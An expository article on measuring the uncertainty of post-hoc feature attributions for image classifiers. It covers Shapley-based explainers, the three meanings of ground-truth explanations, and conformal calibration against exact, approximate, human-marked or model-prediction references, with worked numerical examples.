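# Measuring the uncertainty of post-hoc explanations without ground-truth explanations

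## What a post-hoc explanation is and how it can be wrong

An image classifier is a function, learned from labelled photographs, that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.9 for "horse" and 0.02 for "car". In a modern neural network, this function is too large for anyone to see from reading it why a picture got a particular score. A post-hoc explanation is an account of one prediction, produced after training and without changing the model. For images, it is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a region, or in other settings a column of a table) a number for its contribution to the prediction. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours over the picture. The algorithm that computes the numbers is called an explainer.

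Explainers seldom attach a measure of confidence to their output. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) point out that earlier methods that did attach one needed "ground-truth explanations" for calibration, which may be unavailable, particularly for images. How serious this problem is depends on what counts as a correct explanation, and researchers use "ground truth" to mean at least three different things.

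### One photograph, two heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older classifier built on Fisher vectors, which are statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The researchers then made heatmaps for a horse photograph with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model until every pixel holds a share of it.

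The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector model's was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained only a source tag (a small text credit). About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag. Nobody had noticed because people don't usually look through ten thousand photographs one by one.

Seeing an explanation can change whether people trust a model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and 10 of the students trusted the model. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did. A misleading heatmap would presumably have increased their trust just as easily.

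### Value functions, baselines and a small Shapley value

Many explainers query the model on pictures with some features removed. The value function v(S) is the model's output for the chosen class when only the features in the set S are kept. A classifier needs a complete picture, so the explainer replaces the removed features with a baseline, which can be black, uniform grey, a blurred copy of the same picture, or pixels from another photograph.

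There are also different ways to fill in the missing values. One can draw them at random from the data regardless of the remaining values, draw them to fit the remaining values, or use the same fixed values every time. Alkhatib and Lowry use fixed values, mainly because this is simple and works with many kinds of explainer.

The features are also a choice. Scoring pixels individually gives speckled maps and a very long list of features, so many methods first group adjacent, similar pixels into superpixels and treat each superpixel as one feature.

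Suppose we cut the horse photograph into two superpixels, A with the horse and rider and B with the rest of the scene, including the tag. In this invented example, the model gives "horse" a score of 0.9 for the whole photograph, 0.5 when only A remains, 0.3 when only B remains and 0.1 when the baseline covers everything. A's contribution depends on whether B is present, because adding A raises the score by 0.4 when B is covered and by 0.6 when B is visible. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages a feature's gain over all the orders in which features can be added.

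| Order | Gain credited to A | Gain credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the blank picture's 0.1 and the whole picture's 0.9. Shapley values always add up this way. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP framework on the fact that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values have this property while also giving nothing to absent features and never lowering a feature's score when its contribution to the model rises. This uniqueness holds for a fixed value function, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

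The other difficulty is the amount of computation. With d features there are 2^d subsets to query, or about a million for 20 superpixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the practical limit for exact calculation at around that number. Shapley values for images are therefore nearly always estimates.

### Six explainers

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out random selections of superpixels and records the model's output for each altered picture. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to pictures closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution, which is usually limited to a few superpixels so that a person can understand it.

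KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression with different weights. It gives a picture with k of its d features kept the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d, and it requires the formula to match the model's output exactly on the blank and the whole picture. Lundberg and Lee showed that the resulting coefficients are the Shapley values. In the two-superpixel case, the two half-pictures get equal weight. Fitting them alone would give coefficients of 0.4 and 0.2, but the coefficients must sum to 0.8, so the regression splits the missing 0.2 evenly and returns 0.5 and 0.3. With more features, KernelSHAP queries only a sample of the subsets, so its coefficients only approximate the Shapley values.

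Solving a regression for every picture is slow, so *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second neural network to output the whole attribution in one pass. Training does not use correct Shapley values. Each attribution the network outputs implies a score for a randomly masked version of the picture, and training reduces the squared difference between that score and the model's actual score for the masked picture.

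Saliency, an older and simpler method, uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the input image, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes in a single backward pass. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a high-scoring pixel as one where a small change would most change the prediction. Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. It divides the score exactly among the pixels only when the model is linear.

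Both gradient methods can miss an important feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. GradientSHAP avoids this problem by taking gradients at points between a baseline and the picture. For each draw, it picks a random baseline from the data and a random point on the straight line from that baseline to the picture, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the picture and the baseline. It averages the results over many draws.

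### Three things called ground truth

In the FastSHAP paper, ground truth means the exact value of a defined quantity, the Shapley value. Jethani and colleagues measured how far their network's output was from the true Shapley values on four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 columns. They estimated the true values by running KernelSHAP until it converged. These estimates are very good but not exact, since a dataset with 96 columns has too many subsets of columns to enumerate.

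A second meaning is the model's actual dependence on its inputs. Sometimes an experimenter can know this in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. They could then read these "gold" words directly from the model, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. A large image network has no such list, so experimenters have to change the picture and watch the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply weakened the Fisher-vector model's decision and left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

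The third meaning is a region that a person has marked as relevant, typically by drawing a box or outline around the object. For images, this is by far the easiest of the three to collect. Sarpong and Commey object that scoring a heatmap by its overlap with such a box confuses whether the heatmap looks plausible to a person with whether it is faithful to the model.

The tagged horse photograph shows that the three can differ widely. A person asked to mark the evidence for "horse" would outline the horse, and the Fisher-vector model's heatmap is wrong when judged against that outline. But the heatmap is right about what the model actually depends on, as the cutting and pasting confirmed.

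The exact Shapley value can disagree with both. If the baseline is another photograph from the same source, with the same tag in the same corner, "removing" the tag replaces it with an identical one. The output does not change, so the tag's exact Shapley value is zero. This value is correct for a comparison between two tagged photographs, but it does not show whether the model uses the tag.

Actual dependence is probably the better standard for most purposes, but testing it still involves choosing a baseline. Anyone who cuts a tag out of a picture has to fill the gap with something, and the patched picture may be unlike anything in the training data. The tag result is convincing because removing the tag and inserting it, two quite different interventions, supported the same conclusion.

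The complaint that images lack ground-truth explanations therefore covers three situations. First, exact values exist but take too much computation to obtain at fine resolution. Second, we can test dependence one intervention at a time, but we have no complete map of it to compare a heatmap with. Third, human markings are plentiful, and a calibration method such as conformal prediction, which turns past errors into ranges with a guaranteed success rate, could use them, but the guarantee would then be about agreement with people.

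### Four sources of uncertainty

A post-hoc explanation can be wrong because the explainer queried the model too few times. An explainer that samples masked pictures gives a somewhat different attribution on every run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much attributions can differ on tabular data. It reports two runs of the same SHAP estimator on the same credit model and the same rejected applicant. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the other. The model was highly confident in the rejection both times.

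There is a correct answer here, the exact Shapley value for the chosen value function. More queries slowly bring the estimate closer to it. When the explainer averages over randomly drawn orders of the features, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

**Error in a learned explainer.** FastSHAP approximates the same correct answer, and Jethani and colleagues prove that its training objective reaches that answer at its global optimum, given enough data and a sufficiently expressive network. An ordinary training run doesn't show whether it reached that optimum. The error can be small: on three of the tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Rerunning a trained explainer network doesn't reveal the error, because the network returns the same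 attribution for the same input every time. Measuring the error requires computing a slower estimate for comparison.

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) divides up the errors differently. For methods in the LIME family, it lists four sources: a finite number of samples, randomness in drawing them, a poor fit of the simple formula to the model, and noise in the model's predictions. The first two result from querying the model too few times. An ordinary image classifier has almost no prediction noise, because it gives the same output for the same pixels.

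An additive explanation can fit the model poorly even when its Shapley values are exact. In the two-superpixel example, the formula predicts 0.6 for A alone and 0.4 for B alone, but the model gives 0.5 and 0.3. The regression used all four possible pictures and still misses by 0.1 in both cases, because A and B together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and an additive formula has no term for that. An error bar around the Shapley values can therefore shrink to zero while the formula still simplifies what the model does.

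**Variation between equally good models.** A network retrained from a different random start may reach the same accuracy in a different way. Each of the resulting models has its own correct attribution, and whether the variation between these attributions counts as uncertainty depends on what the user wants to know. A hospital that has installed one network wants to know about that network, so the others it could have trained are irrelevant. A scientist who wants to learn which parts of a scan carry information about a disease has a problem if ten equally accurate networks highlight ten different places, and no single model's attribution is the correct answer to that question. The horse photograph is an extreme example, in which the heatmap for one classifier marks the rider and the heatmap for a classifier of a different design marks the tag. Both heatmaps are correct for their own models.

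Sometimes there is no correct answer to how much credit each input deserves until someone chooses a baseline. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁·x₂, at the point where both equal 1. Compared with the baseline (0, 0), each input gets half of the credit. Compared with the baseline (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Neither result is wrong, and no number of queries to the model will reconcile them.

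The choice of feature unit can limit an explanation in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture.

Reducing the variation between runs can also change the quantity being estimated. Hwang and colleagues fill in removed features using 100 rows of background data. If the rows are drawn at random from the training set, a different draw gives another estimate of the same quantity. If a clustering algorithm instead condenses the training set into 100 representative rows, the runs agree better, but they estimate the Shapley value for a different background, which can be far from the value for the full training data. Someone who looked only at agreement between runs would prefer the condensed background and not notice that the quantity had changed.

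Specialists have not agreed on a default baseline. Sarpong and Commey describe one dispute over correlated features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that removed features should be filled in without regard to the remaining ones, because any other method confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply that this tests the model on inputs it will never receive. Sarpong and Commey themselves hold that dependence on the baseline is not a defect as long as the researcher states which baseline was used and does not present the result as the only possible one. That seems right, but it means that an error bar computed with a grey baseline applies only to that baseline, and the heatmap for a blurred baseline may lie well outside it.

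## Why offline calibration needs reference explanations

A user can trust an explainer more if its attributions are usually within 0.04 of the correct values than if they are often off by 0.3. Split conformal prediction, also known as inductive conformal prediction, measures an explainer's errors on cases where the correct attributions are known and uses the size of those errors to put an interval around each new attribution. The original form of conformal prediction required a separately trained model for every new case, but the split version needs only one trained model and some data held back for measuring errors. This is offline calibration, because all the measuring happens once, before anyone uses the explainer.

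### The 18th of 19 errors

Suppose a fast explainer estimates how much an applicant's income contributed to a credit model's output, and a slow, exact explainer can compute the correct value. The user wants intervals that miss the correct value in at most 10% of cases. The calibration has four steps.

1. Set aside 19 cases that played no part in building the fast explainer.
2. For each case, run both explainers and record the error, which is the absolute difference between the fast attribution and the correct one.
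3. Sort the errors and take the 18th smallest. The position is the number of cases plus one, times the desired success rate, rounded up if necessary: 20 × 0.9 = 18. Say this error is 0.04.
4. For a new case, run only the fast explainer. If it returns 0.21, report an interval from 0.17 to 0.25.

An interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the correct value. Coverage is 90% here, as we can see by considering the new case's error together with the 19 calibration errors. If the 20 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest (leaving ties aside). The interval misses the correct value only if the new error is larger than at least 18 of the 19 calibration errors. It must then rank 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening.

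Taking the 17th of the 19 errors would give a coverage of only 85%, and this mistake is easy to make. Alkhatib and Lowry's summary of the procedure gives a condition that counts the errors less than or equal to the threshold and then adds one, which selects the 17th. Counting only the errors strictly below the threshold selects the 18th. With 1,000 calibration cases, the same mistake lowers coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point.

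This argument holds regardless of the fast explainer's quality. An explainer that produced random explanations would have large calibration errors and therefore wide intervals, but those intervals would still have 90% coverage. Researchers in this field therefore compare methods by the width of their intervals.

The 90% is an average over all possible calibration sets and new cases, so the coverage from any particular set may be higher or lower. With 19 calibration cases, about one set in 12 will give intervals that cover less than 80% of future cases. With 999, coverage typically deviates from 90% by only about one percentage point.

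Exchangeability is weaker than independence but easy to violate. It fails if the calibration cases are applicants to one bank and the new cases are applicants to another. It also fails if the fast explainer was trained on the calibration cases, because its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new cases.

### Where the correct attribution comes in

Step 2 requires knowing the correct attribution. In most applications of conformal prediction, the correct answer becomes known later. For example, if a model predicts the price of a house, the sale price reveals the error. No later event reveals the correct attribution for a prediction, so someone has to compute it or make a judgement about it. The rank argument would work for any score computed in the same way for old and new cases, including scores that need no reference explanation, but an interval around an attribution requires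 a score that measures the attribution's error.

Step 4 uses no references, so the method needs only a few hundred or a few thousand reference explanations, but they must be computed for the model being explained. Alkhatib's doctoral thesis, *Addressing Shortcomings of Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (2025), found that the fidelity of approximate explanations can vary with the model, the dataset and the explanation method. A threshold of 0.04 found for one network therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and anyone who retrains the network has to compute new references.

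### Intervals for tables of data

Reference explanations take little compute when the model consists of decision trees and the data is a table. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through every subset of features. For M features, this replaces a factor of 2^M in the running time of the direct calculation with the square of the trees' depth. With 100 features and trees six levels deep, the factor falls from 2^100 to 36.

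In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) used TreeSHAP's output as the reference. They trained two kinds of regression model to predict TreeSHAP's importance score for each column from a row of the table and the explained model's prediction for that row. One was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and needed a separate regressor for every column. The other was a neural network with two layers of 1,024 units, which produced all the scores at once. The researchers then calibrated each column separately, at 95% coverage, on 30 public datasets with between 5 and 500 columns.

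The width of an interval is measured as a fraction of the range of TreeSHAP values for that column, so an interval of width 1 is no more informative than the range itself. For XGBoost in its plainest form, the average width was between 0.012 and 0.193, depending on the dataset. The neural network did much worse on some datasets.

| Dataset | Columns | XGBoost, all columns | Neural network, all columns | XGBoost, top 10 columns | Neural network, top 10 columns |
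|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 28 | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.100 |
| Churn | 32 | 0.100 | 25.484 | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Phishing | 68 | 0.029 | 20.484 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| Adult | 105 | 0.019 | 3.800 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| Madelon | 500 | 0.128 | 2.792 | 0.242 | 0.588 |

An interval 25 times as wide as the range of possible values is useless, but the network's intervals averaged only 0.2 in width on the ten most important columns of the same dataset. The enormous averages probably come from columns that hardly affect the model. TreeSHAP's values for such a column are all close to zero, so even a tiny error is many times larger than their range. Madelon is more worrying for image data, because it has the most columns in the table and the network's intervals spanned more than half of the range even for its ten most important ones.

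Alkhatib and colleagues did not report how often the intervals contained TreeSHAP's value on the test data. They relied on the theory for coverage and judged the results by interval width. That would be fine if they had used the calibration data only for calibration, but they also used it to choose the settings of the model being explained. Strictly, this breaks the symmetry between calibration and test cases. The effect is probably small, because they chose the settings for accurate predictions and not for attributions that are easy to imitate, but measuring coverage on the test data would have settled the question.

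They also tried to make the intervals narrower for easy cases. They divided each calibration error by an estimate of the case's difficulty, found the threshold for these scaled errors, and multiplied it by the difficulty of each new case. If the threshold is 0.05, a case with difficulty 0.5 gets an interval of ±0.025 and a case with difficulty 2 gets ±0.1. The faster estimates of difficulty included the model's lack of confidence in its prediction and the distance of the case from typical members of each class. A slower one compared each case with its nearest neighbours. None of them changed the widths by a statistically significant amount. The nearest-neighbour estimate was also too slow for an explainer meant to be fast. On the largest test set, of 9,853 rows, XGBoost took 262 seconds with it, compared with 6 seconds for TreeSHAP itself.

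The plain version of XGBoost was often faster than TreeSHAP. It took 0.28 seconds instead of 2.1 for the 4,902 test rows of the Higgs data, but 0.32 seconds instead of 0.20 for a dataset on credit card fraud. The savings were small because TreeSHAP was not very slow, which is also why the researchers could compute reference explanations for whole calibration sets. The method would save much more time where each reference takes minutes. Someone who needs millions of explanations could compute a thousand with the slow explainer and then use the model trained to imitate it for the rest.

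### From single columns to whole explanations

Separate 95% intervals for each column don't guarantee 95% coverage for the explanation as a whole. With ten columns, the chance that all ten intervals are right at once is about 60% if their errors are independent, and it can be as low as 50%. Lowering each interval's error rate to 0.5% guarantees 95% coverage for all ten together, but this takes at least 199 calibration cases, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of calibration errors. With 500 columns, the minimum is 9,999 cases.

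Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024) avoided this problem by giving one guarantee for the whole explanation in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*. They criticised the earlier method for treating each feature's score separately from the others in the same explanation. In the new method, a regression model estimates how similar an approximate explanation is to the exact Shapley values, and conformal prediction puts an interval around that estimate. A user might decide in advance to reject any explanation whose interval reaches below a similarity of 0.8.

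Alkhatib and colleagues tested this on 20 public tabular datasets, again explaining XGBoost models. They reserved a fifth of the data for calibration and another fifth for testing, and compared three ways of estimating how hard an explanation is to approximate. They describe the intervals as tight enough for a user to decide whether to trust an explanation.

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the measure used. *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data* (Alkhatib and Boström, 2024), a separate study of a fast explainer without conformal intervals, used two measures. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and Spearman's correlation compares only their order. In the horse photograph, the two superpixels have Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.3. An approximation of 0.25 and 0.15 gets a perfect score on both measures, although both values are half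 what they should be. An approximation that swaps the two values gets 0.88 for cosine similarity and −1, the worst possible score, for Spearman's correlation. A single score also doesn't show which feature has the wrong attribution, while the intervals for separate columns are at least meant to.

In both methods, the exact values or TreeSHAP's output had to exist for every calibration case.

### What exact references would cost for images

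TreeSHAP doesn't work on the neural networks that classify photographs, so computing exact Shapley values for these networks generally means querying them on every subset of features. A photograph divided into 50 superpixels has 2^50 subsets, or about 10^15. At 1,000 queries a second, that would take more than 35,000 years. At the common input size of 224 × 224, a photograph has 50,176 pixels, and the number of subsets of those pixels has more than 15,000 digits.

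Exact references are possible if the features are coarse enough. With 14 superpixels there are 16,384 subsets, and at the same speed a calibration set of 1,000 photographs would take less than five hours. With 20 superpixels it would take 12 days, and each additional superpixel doubles the time. But dividing a picture into only 14 or 20 regions makes the explanation coarse too. The source tag in the corner of the horse photograph would probably share a region with the grass around it, so the attribution could not separate the two.

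Some special cases have shortcuts. Alkhatib and colleagues mention h-Shap, which calculates exact Shapley coefficients for images by dividing a picture into quarters, then dividing the quarters that matter, and so on. It is exact only if a picture belongs to the class whenever at least one of its parts does. That assumption is reasonable for finding a lesion in a scan, since one lesion is enough, but it doesn't hold for a classifier that recognizes a horse only when both the head and the legs are present.

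FastSHAP, devised by Jethani and colleagues, can learn Shapley values for images without reference explanations because its training only has to keep reducing the loss. Calibration needs references because it has to measure how far the explainer's output is from the correct values. This distance can't be read from the loss, since even the exact Shapley values usually do not bring the loss to zero. Someone who sees a loss of 0.03 cannot tell whether the best possible loss is 0.03 or 0.01.

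The imitators in the 2023 study would also be hard to use on images. XGBoost gave narrower intervals than the neural network, but it needs one regressor per feature, or 50,176 for the pixels of one small image. Superpixels would require fewer, but the seventh superpixel may be sky in one photograph and a wheel in the next, unlike a table column, which always holds the same kind of information.

### Calibrating to an approximate reference

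If exact values are too expensive, a natural idea is to calibrate against a good approximation. We can work out what this does to the guarantee. For one superpixel in a new photograph, let T be the exact Shapley value, R the value that the approximate reference method would return, and P the output of the fast explainer. The distance from P to T cannot be larger than the distance from P to R plus the distance from R to T:

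|P − T| ≤ |P − R| + |R − T|

Calibrating against the approximate references gives a threshold q such that |P − R| is at most q with probability at least 1 − e. Suppose also that the reference R is within d of the exact value T with probability at least 1 − h. The interval from P − (q + d) to P + (q + d) can miss T only if at least one of these two bounds fails, which happens with probability at most e + h, whether or not the two failures are related. So the widened interval covers T with probability at least 1 − e − h.

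In the earlier example, P was 0.21, q was 0.04 and e was 10%. If the reference is within 0.02 of the truth with 95% probability, the interval widens to [0.15, 0.27], and its guaranteed coverage falls to 85%. To get back to 90%, we would have to calibrate at an error rate of 5%. With 19 calibration cases, we would then use the largest error instead of the second largest, which widens the interval again.

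The bound is useful only if someone can supply d and h. This is possible for Shapley values, because averaging a superpixel's gains over random orders gives an unbiased estimate. If the model outputs a probability, each gain lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random orders are then enough for an estimate within 0.02 of the true value with 95% probability.

Going through one order of 50 superpixels takes 49 new queries and gives a gain for each superpixel. A photograph therefore needs about 900,000 queries, which take 15 minutes at 1,000 queries a second, and a calibration set of 1,000 photographs takes about ten days. One exact answer would take 35,000 years. The inequality also allows for the largest possible variation in the gains, so fewer orders will often be enough. Making the statement hold for all 50 superpixels at once roughly doubles the number of orders.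 For a few dozen superpixels, then, the claim that images have no reference explanations is too strong, because a researcher who is willing to wait can compute good approximate ones.

It is close to true for single pixels. The same calculation would take nearly 11 days for one photograph, and the result would be worthless because the uncertainty of 0.02 would be at least about a thousand times the average attribution. The attributions of all 50,176 pixels add up to at most 1, so their average is at most about 0.00002.

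Many possible references have no known d. The 2023 method works with any explainer that returns additive scores, so one could calibrate against LIME, or against KernelSHAP stopped after 2,000 queries. The intervals would then cover that explainer's scores at the stated rate. If LIME's scores were always 0.05 too high, an imitator would learn the same bias, and its calibration errors would stay small. The intervals would be narrow and could miss the correct value nearly every time. They would still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether the imitator is a good substitute for LIME.

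Random noise in the reference does less harm than a systematic error. The noise makes the calibration errors larger, so the intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

### Calibrating to what people marked

Human judgement is the other obvious source of references, and at least one conformal method for text already uses it. Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked language models to answer medical questions and to give each word of the question an importance score between 0 and 1. The words scoring above a threshold form the explanation. The references were the words that human annotators, guided by a written explanation of the correct answer, had marked as essential.

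The method controls the share of the marked words that the explanation leaves out, because an interval makes no sense for a set of words. If annotators marked four words and the explanation contains three of them, the loss is 0.25. Lowering the threshold adds words to the explanation, which never increases the loss. The user sets a limit on the average loss, and the calibration looks for the smallest set of words that stays within that limit.

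The calibration also allows for the loss on the new question, which is unknown but cannot exceed 1. With 99 calibration questions and an acceptable average loss of 0.45, the total loss over all 100 questions can be at most 45. The new question could account for 1 of that, so the total loss on the calibration questions can be at most 44, an average of 0.444. If the questions are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new one is then at most 0.45.

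Li and Huai tested this on two sets of medical questions, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with loss limits of 0.45 and 0.8. The measured losses stayed within these limits. For Gemini on the smaller set, the loss was 0.44 under the 0.45 limit. On the larger set, Gemini's explanations averaged 2.99 words at the 0.45 limit. Li and Huai conclude from this that fewer than three words can give a correct explanation with a valid guarantee. But a limit of 0.45 only ensures that explanations include at least 55% of the marked words on average, and a limit of 0.8 ensures at least 20%, both less than most people would expect from a guarantee of correctness.

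A deeper problem is that the guarantee doesn't test whether the explanation reflects how the language model arrived at its answer. Li and Huai stress that it holds however good or bad the importance scores are. If the scores were random, the calibration would lower the threshold until the explanation kept about 55% of the words in each question, which on average would include 55% of the marked ones. The guarantee would then hold even though the scores had no connection with the model's reasoning. Short explanations do show that the scores agree with the annotators, since random scores would need many more words. They don't show whether the model relied on those words, which one could investigate by removing them and asking again.

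The same procedure could be applied to images, with outlines drawn around objects in place of marked words, but it would go wrong for the Fisher-vector model that relied on the source tag. The heatmap has a loss close to 1 when measured against an outline of the horse, so the calibration would lower the threshold until the marked region took in enough of the horse. The explanation would become larger and less accurate, yet its guarantee would be valid. The same calibration might be harmless for a model that does rely on the horse, but a user who already knew which kind of model they had would have less need of the heatmap.

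Human reference explanations are appropriate when the user wants to know how well an explanation agrees with people's judgment. For example, a radiologist might want to be sure that a highlighted region contains most of what colleagues would have circled.

### Images with a planted cause

Researchers can also create images in which they decide what determines the label. CLEVR-XAI pairs computer-generated scenes of simple solids with questions whose relevant objects are known. FunnyBirds contains artificial birds whose parts can be removed one at a time, and XAI-TRIS places small Tetris-like shapes against noisy backgrounds. A calibration set of such images would be large and inexpensive to produce, with a reference explanation for every image.

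Even when we know which features determine the label, we may not know which ones the model uses. If two species of artificial bird differ in both beak and tail, a network can tell them apart by the beak alone. An explanation that gives the tail no credit would then be correct, but it would count as an error against a reference that includes both parts. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by making only one part differ between the species, or by removing parts and checking how the network's output changes. Removing parts is easier with artificial birds than with photographs, because the program can draw the bird without a tail and leave no hole to fill.

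Even perfect references for artificial images would not guarantee coverage on photographs, because the two are not exchangeable. The rank argument holds only if the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. Errors on photographs might well be larger, since real scenes have clutter, shadows and half-hidden objects. Suppose 90% of errors on artificial birds are below 0.04, but only 60% of errors on photographs are. An interval of ±0.04 would then cover the true value for only 60% of photographs, and this could not be detected from the calibration data.

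Smaller changes than the one from drawings to photographs can also cause trouble. Li and Huai calibrated their method on clean medical questions, then ran it on questions with noise added to the wording, and the average loss often exceeded the limit. Their repaired method assumes that the noise replaces at most a fixed number of words with synonyms. For each word, it takes the highest importance score over all the versions of the question that this assumption permits. This restores the guarantee but makes the explanations slightly longer.

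The repair works only if the possible changes can be listed. That is feasible for a few synonyms, but not for the ways a photograph can differ from a drawing. A more general remedy is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This can correct for a calibration set with too many sparrows, but it can't adapt a set of photographs to drawings, because the set contains no drawings to weight more heavily.

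Researchers can plant a cause in real photographs to get a reference explanation for pictures that still look ordinary. For example, they could add a small tag to half of the training pictures, make the tag predict the label, and train a network on them. If removing the tag then changes the network's answers while changes elsewhere do not, the tag is a well-supported reference for that network. But this requires training a new network, and an explainer's errors on a network that relies on one conspicuous tag may be much smaller than its errors on the network the user wanted to understand, which may combine dozens of faint cues.

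## Calibrating against the model's own prediction

For photographs, the correct attribution is usually missing, but the model's own prediction is always available. Alkhatib and Lowry therefore cover everything in a picture except the part that the heatmap marks as important, called the retained region, and check whether the model still predicts the same class. The fidelity of the explanations is the share of pictures that pass this check.

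The check takes one query to the model. It works on unlabelled pictures because it compares the model's prediction for a region with its prediction for the full picture, not with the true class. If the model classifies a husky as a wolf, a region passes when the model still predicts "wolf".

The Fisher-vector model relied on the source tag, so a small region around the tag would probably pass this calibration. Calibrating against human outlines would instead enlarge the region to include the horse.

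An explanation can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose a model would answer "horse" from either the rider or the tag alone. A heatmap that marks the tag but not the rider passes, although the model uses both. The check can only help decide how much of the picture to keep. It doesn't use the sizes of the attributions inside the region, so it can't put an error bar on an attribution of 0.3.

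The result also depends on how the picture is covered. A model has to assign some class even to a completely covered picture. If a classifier for dogs and cats predicts "cat" for such a picture, many cat pictures will pass with almost any region, because an uninformative region doesn't change the prediction.

### Ten thresholds

The calibration has five steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every calibration image.
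2. Choose a threshold, keep the pixels that score at or above it, and set the others to the baseline.
3. Start with a threshold so high that only the top pixels remain, and lower it until the model predicts the same class as for the full picture. Record this threshold.
4. Sort the recorded thresholds of all the calibration images and pick a low one, at a rank that depends on the acceptable error rate.
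5. For a new image, compute the heatmap and keep every pixel that scores at or above the picked threshold.

Alkhatib and Lowry standardise the colours of their images, so their baseline of zero is the average colour of the training set. They try 99 thresholds per image, keeping the top 1%, 2%, up to 99% of the pixels. Their largest calibration set of 3,188 images needs at most about 316,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes about five minutes, plus the time to compute the heatmaps.

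Suppose ten calibration images give the thresholds 0.12, 0.21, 0.28, 0.33, 0.41, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.83, and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. The calibrated threshold's rank, counting from the lowest, is the error rate times one more than the number of images, rounded down. Here 0.2 × 11 = 2.2, so the calibrated threshold is the second-lowest, 0.21. If the images are exchangeable, a new image's own threshold is equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks. It falls below 0.21 only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18%. For an error rate of 10%, the rank is 1 and the calibrated threshold is 0.12.

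The formula in the paper picks one rank too high. For an error rate of 20%, it would choose 0.28, but a new image's threshold falls below 0.28 with 27% probability. Alkhatib and Lowry's summary of conformal prediction contains the same mistake, which matters just as little here with calibration sets of 936 to 3,188 images.

### Pixels, superpixels, scaled scores and sums

Alkhatib and Lowry propose four scores for this procedure. The steps above use the pixelwise score, which tends to keep thousands of scattered pixels. These are hard for a person to read and unlike the model's training data.

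Their superpixel score keeps or covers whole superpixels. A superpixel stays if enough of its pixels score at or above the threshold. The published code cuts each picture into about 50 superpixels and by default requires 100 such pixels in each, roughly a tenth of an average superpixel in a 224 × 224 picture. The regions are connected patches, but a superpixel can stay even if most of its pixels score below the threshold.

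Using one threshold for all images is a problem when heatmaps differ in scale. Shapley values divide the model's prediction score among parts of the image, so they are larger when the prediction is more confident. A threshold of 0.12 may keep a third of one image and none of another whose highest attribution is 0.10. The scaled score subtracts each heatmap's mean and divides by its standard deviation before applying the superpixel rule, so two heatmaps with the same pattern but different magnitudes give the same region.

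The summed score of a calibration image is the total absolute attribution of its top pixels, added from the largest down until the model predicts the class. For a new image, the method selects pixels in the same order until their total reaches a high quantile of the calibration scores. This suits heatmaps that spread attribution thinly over many pixels, none of which would pass a fixed threshold.

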